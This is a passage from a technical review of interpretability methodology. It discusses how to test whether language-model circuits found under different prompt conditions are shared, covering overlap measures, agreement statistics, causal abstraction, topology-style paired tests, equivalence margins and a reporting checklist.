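Makou and colleagues found that each circuit had a small advantage on its own condition, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. They argue that the advantage comes from the ablation method, because it vanished when they used zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts. But with zeros, the three largest models gave almost no correct answers, so there was little room for an advantage to appear. With averages, the advantage was not statistically significant, but it was larger in those three models, at 4.8 to 6.9 points. There may therefore be a modest real difference between bands.

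The activation swaps are weaker evidence than they look because they were made at or near the last layer. Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final token position from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output then matched the donor prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But they chose the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and left only two layers remaining in the two largest. After the last layer, only the conversion to logits remains, so a swap there simply replaces one prompt's output with the other's. A swap halfway through the network, where heads are still locating the earlier copy of the phrase, would give better evidence about the mechanism.

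The evaluation method can hide such problems. Many studies keep whole components, so a head with one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the core, the edges shared by every band, from 12% to 97%. Someone who kept whole components would conclude that the core is enough to do the task, when it usually fails on its own.

A further check used EAP-IG instead of ACDC to extract the circuits. EAP-IG circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.28 to 0.60 with ACDC circuits of the same size, and their advantage on their own band never exceeded 4.6 percentage points. At that size, however, the EAP-IG circuits for the four larger models recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy. Larger EAP-IG circuits provide a more informative check because they recovered at least half of the model's accuracy, and their advantage was no greater.

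A test that finds no difference between two circuits is useful only if it can detect a difference when one exists. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. The model must either copy a word from the prompt or use only the final word to look up the answer in a memorized table. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads destroyed copying but spared the lookup, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse.

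On those six models, ACDC circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79. Circuits for different rules averaged 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from circuit size. Transfer efficiency between rules was about −6%, so the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. This was an easy case because one rule relied on attention and the other on MLP blocks. The control doesn't show that the tests would distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their heads, as mechanisms in a language model might.

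Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement, where transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeated extractions from one band. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits had a significant advantage on their own band (1.9 points).

The study by Makou and colleagues covers one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation in the input. Each edge is either included or excluded at all token positions at once, so a circuit would seem to transfer between two bands even if they used the same edge at different positions. The tests also can't detect different features inside a component, and for copying they would probably miss an advantage smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. Makou and colleagues claim only that different edges are insufficient evidence of different mechanisms, not that all structural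 variation is phantom.

### When circuits get different prompts right

Mahale argues nearly the opposite, that the circuits in the large grid of extraction settings for IOI cannot be interchangeable, because interchangeable circuits would succeed on the same prompts. On average, two of these circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, calculated over prompts instead of edges, was 0.015, barely above the chance level of 0.

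Makou and colleagues found that circuits in their four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. That sounds like a clear contrast with 60%, but accurate circuits agree often even when their errors are unrelated. If two circuits have accuracies $p$ and $q$ and make errors independently, their expected agreement is

$$p_e = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Two circuits that are each 95% accurate agree on 90.5% of prompts by chance. Average accuracies in the four larger Pythia models ranged from 88% to 96%, which gives a chance agreement of 79% to 93%, almost exactly the range that Makou and colleagues observed. Their kappa values were near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands, so the two studies' results differ little on this measure.

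Strangely, circuits from the same band agreed less than circuits from different bands. The test data may explain this. Circuits from the same band came from different draws, each with its own test prompts. If the comparison paired prompts by their position in each test set, kappa would be close to zero whatever the circuits did.

The same thing could have lowered Mahale's figure. With five prompt seeds and two prompt variants in the grid, only about one pair of circuits in ten shares both. If the comparison matched prompts by their place in the list, kappa could average 0.015 overall even if it were about 0.15 among circuits tested on identical prompts. That would be close to the values for different bands in the Pythia models. Reporting kappa only for pairs with the same test prompts would show whether this happened.

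The studies also compared very different circuits:

| | Makou and colleagues, four larger models | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and sampled prompts | Seven extraction choices |
| Method | ACDC with one main form of ablation | Variants of edge attribution with seven forms of ablation |
| Circuit size | 2.5% to 13% of edges | 0.03% to 31% of edges |
| Accuracy | 88% to 96% on average | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
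| Agreement by prompt | 78% to 93% | 60% |
| Kappa | Near 0 in the same band, 0.15 to 0.27 between bands | 0.015 |

The low accuracy of Mahale's smallest circuits doesn't fully explain the low kappa. Kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, even as agreement rose from 52% to 92% along with accuracy.

At high accuracy, kappa depends on very few prompts. If two circuits each make 11 errors on 225 prompts, an accuracy of about 95%, kappa is −0.05 when they share no errors, 0.04 when they share one, and 0.14 when they share two. Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise, but the average still reflects only the prompts on which the circuits fail.

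Two circuits may fail on different prompts for reasons that have little to do with the mechanism. Suppose both contain the same name movers, but each lacks a different minor edge that strengthens the right answer. They will fail on different borderline prompts, so kappa will be low even though both copy the name in the same way. High agreement doesn't show that the mechanisms match either, because two different algorithms that both solve the task will agree on nearly every prompt.

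### An experiment that could decide between them

A decisive comparison would start with one model and one task, and use only circuits of equal size that retain most of the model's accuracy. The researcher would vary one extraction choice at a time and repeat each extraction on fresh prompts. They would then test every circuit on the same prompts, using the same ablation and the same corrupted version of each prompt.

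The researcher would record each circuit's logit difference instead of only whether its answers are right or wrong. Easy prompts raise this score for all circuits, so the researcher should first subtract the full model's score. The result shows where each circuit departs from the model, using every prompt instead of only the few errors.

If these departures correlate as strongly between settings as between repeated extractions, the settings give interchangeable circuits, at least on those prompts. If the correlation is high between repeats but low between settings, the result supports Mahale's interpretation. If it is low even between repeats, the test is mostly measuring extraction noise and is inconclusive. Experimenters need to decide beforehand how close two correlations must be to count as equal.

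A second step would test whether the model contains alternative routes. The researcher starts with the intact model, ablates the edges found only in circuit A, and measures the loss in performance, $d_A$. Repeating this on the intact model with the edges found only in circuit B gives $d_B$, and ablating both sets together gives $d_{AB}$. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are close to zero but $d_{AB}$ is large, the two sets can replace each other. If all three are small, the extra edges were probably unnecessary. Makou and colleagues note that their results fit both possibilities, and that only this kind of targeted ablation of several circuits could show that the model has independent routes.

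The experiment should also include a harder positive control than the two-rule task, such as a small model trained on two rules that use many of the same heads.

### The same edges with different signals

Conversely, two circuits with the same edges may compute different things. An edge between two heads shows only that the first head's output affects the second. That output is a long list of numbers, and the second head may read different information from it on different prompts.

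Franco and colleagues developed a tracing method, ACC++, that identifies this information. An attention head decides how much token $d$ should attend to token $s$ by combining their representations $x^d$ and $x^s$ with a fixed matrix. Franco and colleagues split the matrix into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, so that the attention score before normalization becomes

$$\sum_k (x^d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x^s),$$

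where $\sigma_k$ is the strength of pair $k$. A high score for one pair means that token $d$ carries what the head looks for along $u_k$, and token $s$ carries the matching content along $v_k$.

Because each representation is a sum of earlier components' outputs, the method can calculate how much each component contributes along each direction. It removes the most important contributions one at a time until the head stops attending to the token. The removed contributions are the signals, and each becomes an edge labelled with its direction. The method then repeats this process for the components that sent those signals. It needs only one ordinary run of the model and no corrupted prompts.

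Franco and colleagues found groups of IOI prompts that differ systematically in the signals the same heads receive. These signals correspond to different ways of identifying the right name. In one group, a name mover might attend to the right name because of the name's position, and in another because of a nearby word. An ordinary edge comparison would count the name mover's incoming edge as shared.

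The signals appear to matter, since removing some often changed performance on IOI even though it barely altered the residual stream. Interpreting them is harder. An automated procedure found descriptions that fit better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The method explains only why heads attend where they do, which is part of what a circuit computes.

A researcher could make a structural comparison stricter by counting two edges as a match only if they join the same components and carry signals in similar directions. Applying this test to rare and common words would address one of the gaps that Makou and colleagues acknowledge, because the two kinds of words could use the same edges to carry different signals.

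### Matching a circuit to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter test than any of these comparisons. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate steps, links each step to a set of activations in the network, and checks that intervening on a step has the same effect as intervening on its linked activations.

One algorithm for XOR computes "a OR b" and "a AND b", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. With both inputs at 1, it normally outputs 0. If a researcher replaces only the AND step with its value from a run on inputs 1 and 0, that step becomes false and the algorithm outputs 1. If the researcher has correctly located the AND step in the network, copying in the corresponding activations from the network's run on 1 and 0 should also change the network's output to 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which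 the network's output matches the algorithm's.

This test is stricter than faithfulness because it checks predictions about combinations that ordinary inputs never produce. It can also compare circuits without matching their edges or heads, because two circuits that pass for the same algorithm implement the same steps, wherever those steps are located.

But more than one algorithm may pass. In the 18-connection XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms, and both passed perfectly. Together, the two had 159 perfect ways of linking their steps to activations, not counting those already covered by a broader link. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect links rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one. Two circuits could therefore both match algorithm X while one or both also matched algorithm Y.

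XOR may exaggerate the problem because it has only four input combinations, so few different swaps can rule out a wrong algorithm. Language tasks allow many more swaps, but language models also have far more activations that could match a wrong algorithm by chance. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

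One safeguard is to choose the links on one set of prompts and test them, unchanged, on another. Another is to test rival algorithms on swaps where their predicted outputs differ. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction that accounts for all the network's states, so that researchers must justify leaving out any component.

They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Someone who wants to predict or control a model may likewise be satisfied with any of several circuits that work. Showing that a model uses the same mechanism on two prompt sets requires evidence of what the model actually does on both, not just a circuit that could do the job on both.

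## What evidence justifies saying that two circuits are shared

A study that reports a shared circuit may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence. It may mean that the two extractions return the same edges, that they return the same components but not necessarily the same edges, that the components play the same roles, or that the model computes the answer in the same way.

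| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same edges | Edge overlap is high between repeated extractions and about as high between conditions | Overlap between conditions is clearly lower than between repeats, at equal circuit size |
| Same components | The same holds for nodes, and unrelated tasks overlap less | Some nodes return reliably in one condition and never in the other |
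| Same roles | Components pass the same test of function in both conditions | A role matters in one condition but not in the other |
| Same computation | Interventions on intermediate steps have the same predicted effects in both conditions | An intervention breaks one condition and spares the other |

Two circuits with the same edges also have the same components, but shared edges establish little else. Those edges can carry different signals in each circuit. Two circuits can also perform the same computation through different attention heads. Researchers should therefore state whether they are claiming shared components, edges, signals, or computation before they choose a test.

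The copying experiment by Makou and colleagues provides some evidence for shared roles. In Pythia-410M, they labelled eight attention heads as induction heads, which find an earlier copy of a phrase and attend to the word that followed it. Seven of the eight were in the core shared by all five word-frequency conditions, even though the full circuits differed in many edges. But the labels come from attention patterns, so they don't show what the heads copy.

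Sheng and Fu found evidence that circuits in their proof-writing models differ. Some components belonged to the circuit for proofs that combine several rules but not to the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these components in a sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on the simpler ones, a difference that an overlap score could not have shown.

### Comparing conditions with repeats

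For a claim about edges or components, the natural benchmark is repeat similarity, meaning how much circuits overlap when they are extracted repeatedly from fresh prompts of the same type. Suppose a researcher extracts five circuits from fresh prompts of type A and five from fresh prompts of type B, with all ten circuits the same size. These form 45 pairs, 20 within a type and 25 between types. The mean Jaccard index within types minus the mean between types should be near zero if prompt type makes no difference.

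A permutation test shows whether the gap is larger than expected by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels A and B among the ten circuits and recalculates the gap each time. There are 126 ways to divide ten circuits into two groups of five, and the p-value is the share of these divisions with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

The researcher has to shuffle circuits rather than pairs because each circuit occurs in nine of the 45 pairs. One odd extraction therefore changes nine scores, and the 45 scores contain much less information than 45 independent measurements would. Mahale followed the same principle by resampling whole specifications rather than pairs when calculating confidence intervals for the large grid of extraction settings.

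Three circuits from each of two conditions can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.1. With four circuits per condition, there are 35 ways and the minimum is 0.03. Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits for each of five conditions. A test on just two of those conditions could never reach the 5% level, but a test on all 15 circuits could detect a small difference, because they can be divided into five groups of three in about 1.4 million ways.

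The test also assumes that circuits of one type are independent repeats. If all five A circuits come from resamples of one prompt set and all five B circuits from resamples of another, any peculiarity of either set will look like a difference between A and B. Unequal circuit sizes can also make the two types look different. In Pythia-410M, circuits for the rarest of the four word bands kept 4.9% of the edges and those for the most common band kept 4.1%, so the Jaccard index between them could not exceed about 0.84.

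### How much similarity survives a change of condition

A p-value doesn't show how large a difference is. One way to measure its size is to divide the above-chance similarity between conditions by the above-chance similarity between repeats:

$$R = \frac{J_{\text{between}} - J_0}{J_{\text{within}} - J_0}.$$

For Pythia-410M, Makou and colleagues report a mean Jaccard index of 0.446 within conditions and 0.430 between them. The circuits keep about 4.4% of the edges, which gives a chance baseline $J_0$ of about 0.02. The ratio is then

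$$R \approx \frac{0.430 - 0.022}{0.446 - 0.022} \approx 0.96.$$

About 96% of the above-chance repeat similarity remains when the condition changes. Makou and colleagues don't report this ratio; it is calculated here from their averages. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two averages is 0.010 to 0.022, which corresponds to a ratio of roughly 95% to 98%. The same calculation gives 94% to 97% for the other four models.

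The ratio is weak evidence of a shared circuit because the repeat similarity is itself low. An average circuit in Pythia-410M has about 3,500 edges. Two circuits of that size with a Jaccard index of 0.446 share about 62% of their edges, so about 1,360 edges change between repeats of the same condition. Changing the condition replaces only about 55 more. But 55 edges could be enough for a small mechanism that handles only rare words, since the whole greater-than circuit that ACDC found in GPT-2 small had 68 edges.

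In Pythia-410M, the edges that differ between conditions are hard to separate from those that vary between repeats of the same condition. Of the edges that Makou and colleagues found in only one condition, about 1% appeared in all three of that condition's circuits. If repeats agreed almost perfectly, a researcher could list the edges that differ between conditions and ablate them.

The ratio also becomes unstable when the repeat similarity is close to chance. With a baseline of 0.02, a repeat similarity of 0.04 and a between-condition similarity of 0.03, the ratio is 50%. An error of 0.01 in the between-condition similarity would move it to 0% or 100%. The ratio should therefore always be reported with both similarities.

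### Testing which tree fits better

Biologists use tests of tree topology, or branching order, to check whether the data fit one tree significantly worse than another. These tests don't depend on how much the two trees overlap. They usually measure fit by the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of the data given a tree and a model of sequence change. The log-likelihood is a sum over alignment columns, so two trees can be compared column by column.

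The Kishino-Hasegawa (KH) test does this. If $d_i$ is the log-likelihood of column $i$ under the first tree minus its log-likelihood under the second, and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of these differences over $n$ columns, the test statistic is essentially

$$z = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{s_d\sqrt{n}}.$$

A large value means the first tree's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance in which columns the biologist sampled. Two trees with very different shapes can still fit about equally well, in which case the data don't justify choosing between them.

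The KH test assumes that the biologist chose both trees before seeing the data. In practice, one of them is usually the tree that fits those same data best, so part of its lead is luck. *Phylogenetic Analyses* describes the KH test as invalid in this situation. The Shimodaira-Hasegawa (SH) test corrects for the selection but tends to be very conservative, so it seldom rejects a tree. Shimodaira developed the approximately unbiased (AU) test, which uses a form of bootstrap support, to address that problem. *A python-based automated pipeline for phylogenetic tree construction* runs all three kinds of test and treats the AU test as the main criterion.

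Markowski and Susko (2023), in *Performance of Topology Tests under Extreme Selection Bias*, show how much the choice of test matters. In one of their examples, six HIV sequences have 105 possible trees, and the best tree's log-likelihood is 3.96 higher than the runner-up's. The table includes a chi-square test, which does not correct for selection.

| Test | p-value for the runner-up | Trees it does not reject at the 5% level |
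|---|---|---|
| SH | 0.87 | 15 |
| AU | 0.26 | 3 |
| KH | 0.20 | 3 |
| Chi-square | 0.005 | 1 |

The trees that a test doesn't reject form a confidence set, which should contain the true tree at least 95% of the time. In simulations, the KH test almost always met this standard despite its theoretical flaw, so Markowski and Susko recommend abandoning the still more conservative SH test. In the hardest case, eight species had split all at once, so every branching order was equally correct, and the AU test's confidence sets contained a given correct tree only 11% of the time.

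### The same test for circuits

For circuits, faithfulness can take the place of likelihood and prompts the place of columns. Suppose a researcher has one circuit from type A prompts and another of equal size from type B prompts. The researcher runs both on new type B prompts, with the same ablation and the same corrupted versions. A circuit's error on a prompt is the absolute difference between its score and the full model's. For prompt $i$,

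$$d_i = \text{error of A's circuit} - \text{error of B's circuit}.$$

If the mean of $d_i$ is clearly above zero, A's circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on type B prompts worse than B's own circuit does. Pairing the errors by prompt removes much of the variation caused by some prompts being harder than others. The researcher then repeats the comparison on type A prompts, because one circuit can work on the other's prompts even when the reverse isn't true.

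Selection can bias this test as well. If a researcher extracts 20 equally good circuits for type B and keeps the one with the lowest measured error, that error will be about 1.9 standard errors too low on average, assuming independent measurement errors. Biologists need special corrections because a gene has a limited number of columns, but circuit researchers can often generate more prompts. An ordinary paired test is enough if they extract circuits from one set of prompts, choose among them on another and compare the chosen circuits on a third.

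If the prompts come from a few templates, the standard error should reflect the variation between templates. The result applies only to the two circuits tested. A general claim about the conditions requires several circuits from each condition, with the circuit again as the unit of analysis.

### Showing that a difference is small

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two circuits work equally well, because it may have used too few prompts to detect a difference. To support a claim of sameness, the researcher has to choose an equivalence margin in advance, which is the smallest difference that would matter. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is at least this large. The researcher can reject that assumption at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

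Suppose errors are fractions of the full model's average score, the margin is 0.05, and the differences $d_i$ have a standard deviation of 0.30. Four possible results look like this:

| Prompts | Mean difference | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.03 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
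| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.10 | Yes | No |

The first result is inconclusive, although a careless researcher might report it as evidence of a shared circuit. In the third result, the circuits differ reliably, but by too little to matter. If two circuits are equally good, a researcher needs about 390 prompts for a 90% chance of demonstrating it with this margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed.

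Makou and colleagues' results for Pythia-410M show that a difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to support equivalence. In their transfer test with values from corrupted prompts, the edges added for one condition raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points more on that condition than on the others. This difference is significant, but its confidence interval is about 1 to 2 points, so it would support equivalence with a margin of 5 points. When they ablated with averages instead, the difference was 6.8 points, which would not support equivalence with that margin even though it was not significant.

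No standard margin exists for circuits. A sensible one would be about as large as the differences in faithfulness between repeated extractions from one condition, since with a smaller margin, ordinary extraction noise would count as a real difference. It should also be much smaller than the drop in faithfulness from using an unrelated task's circuit, because a test that an unrelated circuit can pass is not evidence that two circuits are shared.

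### The 0.8 bar

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as a standard for the stability of one circuit under resampling. It could mislead in both directions if used as a standard for sharing. For example, if repeated extractions overlap by 0.98 within each condition and by 0.82 between conditions, both figures exceed 0.8 even though the change of condition reliably alters the circuit.

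Conversely, circuits can score below 0.8 and still be interchangeable in practice. None of the five models that Makou and colleagues tested reached 0.8 even within a condition, yet their circuits transferred between prompt samples almost without loss. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index counts all edges equally and might miss a stable core of important ones. They recommend that researchers whose circuits score below 0.8 add a caveat about the circuits' structure. This is a reasonable use of the threshold, because a claim about particular edges requires those edges to recur when the extraction is repeated.

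### Hypothesis tests for single circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests for whether a circuit accounts for a model's behaviour. Their equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's on a random prompt, the null hypothesis, which the test assumes until the data contradict it, is

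$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in their experiments. Their independence test removes the circuit and asks whether the rest of the model still has scores that depend statistically on the full model's. Their minimality test looks for edges in the circuit that matter no more than randomly added ones.

Shi and colleagues applied these tests to six known circuits. Two came from transformers built to run a known program, and both passed every test. The other four came from trained models, and all four failed the equivalence test. An induction circuit passed the other two, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three.

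The failures are informative because the data were strong enough to reject the null hypothesis. A pass is harder to interpret. The null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so passing is easier with a small dataset. For example, a circuit that scores lower than the full model on 75% of prompts would still pass the equivalence test about 77% of the time with 20 prompts, but almost never with 200. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real problem.

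Reversing the null hypothesis would fix this. The circuit would then pass only if the data ruled out that it beats the model on fewer than 40% or more than 60% of prompts. A circuit that truly beats the model half the time would need about 270 prompts for a 90% chance of passing. The test would still ignore the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores slightly higher than the model on half the prompts and far lower on the other half would pass. A margin for the size of the error is therefore more useful.

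Shi and colleagues also compare circuits with random ones, and a circuit passes only if it is more faithful than at least 90% of them. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. But this is a modest standard, since they could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit without making it less faithful. Beating random circuits in both conditions isn't enough to show that a circuit is shared, because it could still be much less faithful in one condition than the circuit extracted for that condition.

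### Mahale's rule for filing claims

Mahale also proposes a standard for filing circuit-based claims under the EU's AI Act. If $\pi^*$ is the share of defensible settings that lead to the most common claim and $\alpha$ is the tolerance, a company may file that claim if

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. The most common claim in the grid had a 41% share and failed at all three. Even the vaguest version, which allowed just two statements, reached 73% and also failed.

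The rule usefully ignores differences between circuits that don't affect the claim, but its loosest tolerance allows a lot of disagreement. If 80% of settings lead to one claim, two randomly chosen settings lead to different claims 32% to 36% of the time, depending on how the remaining 20% are split among other claims. This exceeds Mahale's 20% limit on disagreement between settings. Meeting that limit would require about 89% of settings to lead to the same claim.

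The share also depends on which settings are in the grid, since adding ten similar variants of one method would give that method more weight. And agreement between settings doesn't make a claim true, because a rule that turned every circuit into the same statement would always produce agreement.

Researchers could still adapt the idea by treating "shared" or "not shared" as the claim and reporting the fraction of defensible settings that support it. They should tell readers if the conclusion changes when they switch from EAP-IG to ACDC, or from one form of ablation to another.

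### A case of zero overlap

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) inferred that a small transformer makes two consecutive predictions by different mechanisms, partly because the circuits for them have no edges in common. They trained the transformer on sequences of vectors in which a fixed matrix turns each vector into the next. Each input interrupts several of these sequences and later resumes one, with a label showing which. The model has to predict the first two vectors after the label. It needs the label to predict the first, but for the second it can ignore the label and work out from the first vector which sequence has resumed.

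The researchers used edge pruning to find a circuit for each prediction:

| Circuit | Edges | Squared error, first prediction | Squared error, second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Circuit for the first prediction | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Circuit for the second prediction | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The lack of overlap is weak evidence on its own. Two random circuits of these sizes would share 0.24 edges on average and none about 78% of the time. Daniels and colleagues also don't report extracting a circuit more than once for the same prediction. If two such extractions also shared few or no edges, the lack of overlap would not be evidence of a difference between the predictions.

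The errors are more informative, since each circuit does much worse on the other prediction. But pruning for one prediction can remove edges that only the other needs. The result therefore shows that neither circuit is sufficient for both predictions, but the full model might still use some of the same parts for both. The researchers also pruned the model on a single arrangement of five sequences without separate test data, so the circuits may be specific to that arrangement. They recommend using more arrangements and a proper test set in future work.

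Their experiments on the model's inputs provide stronger evidence. Swapping the label for that of another sequence in the input made the fully trained model's first prediction much worse but hardly changed its later predictions. They then made all the sequences pass through the same vector just after the label, so that this vector no longer indicated which sequence had resumed. The error on the second prediction rose from about 0.01 to about 1, even though the label still identified the sequence.

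The model therefore relies on the label for the first prediction and mainly on the preceding vectors for the second. This is good evidence that the two predictions use different computations, because each change to the input disrupts one prediction and has little effect on the other. The separation is incomplete, because late in training a label that had not yet appeared in the input also disrupted the later predictions. Most of these experiments also used a model from a later training run than the one that produced the circuits, so the two sets of results don't describe exactly the same network.

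The evidence supports the claim that the two predictions use different information, but not that their circuits are completely distinct. The researchers could test the latter by repeating the pruning with new random seeds and arrangements, matching the circuit sizes, and then ablating each circuit in the intact model to see which predictions get worse.

### A reporting checklist

Sheng and Fu ask researchers to state which circuit they report, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others. A study that claims two conditions share a circuit should report:

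1. whether the claim concerns edges, components, roles or the computation;
2. the graph, extraction method, ablation, corrupted prompts and rule for breaking ties;
3. the circuit sizes, with the chance baseline and the highest possible score for those sizes;
4. the similarity between conditions next to the repeat similarity, from at least four extractions per condition on fresh prompts;
5. a permutation test that shuffles whole circuits;
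6. the faithfulness of each circuit on held-out prompts from both conditions;
7. an equivalence margin chosen in advance, with a confidence interval for the difference;
8. the same tests on an unrelated task and on a pair of mechanisms known to differ;
9. the share of defensible extraction settings that lead to the same verdict;
10. for separately trained models, how the researchers matched the components before comparing circuits.
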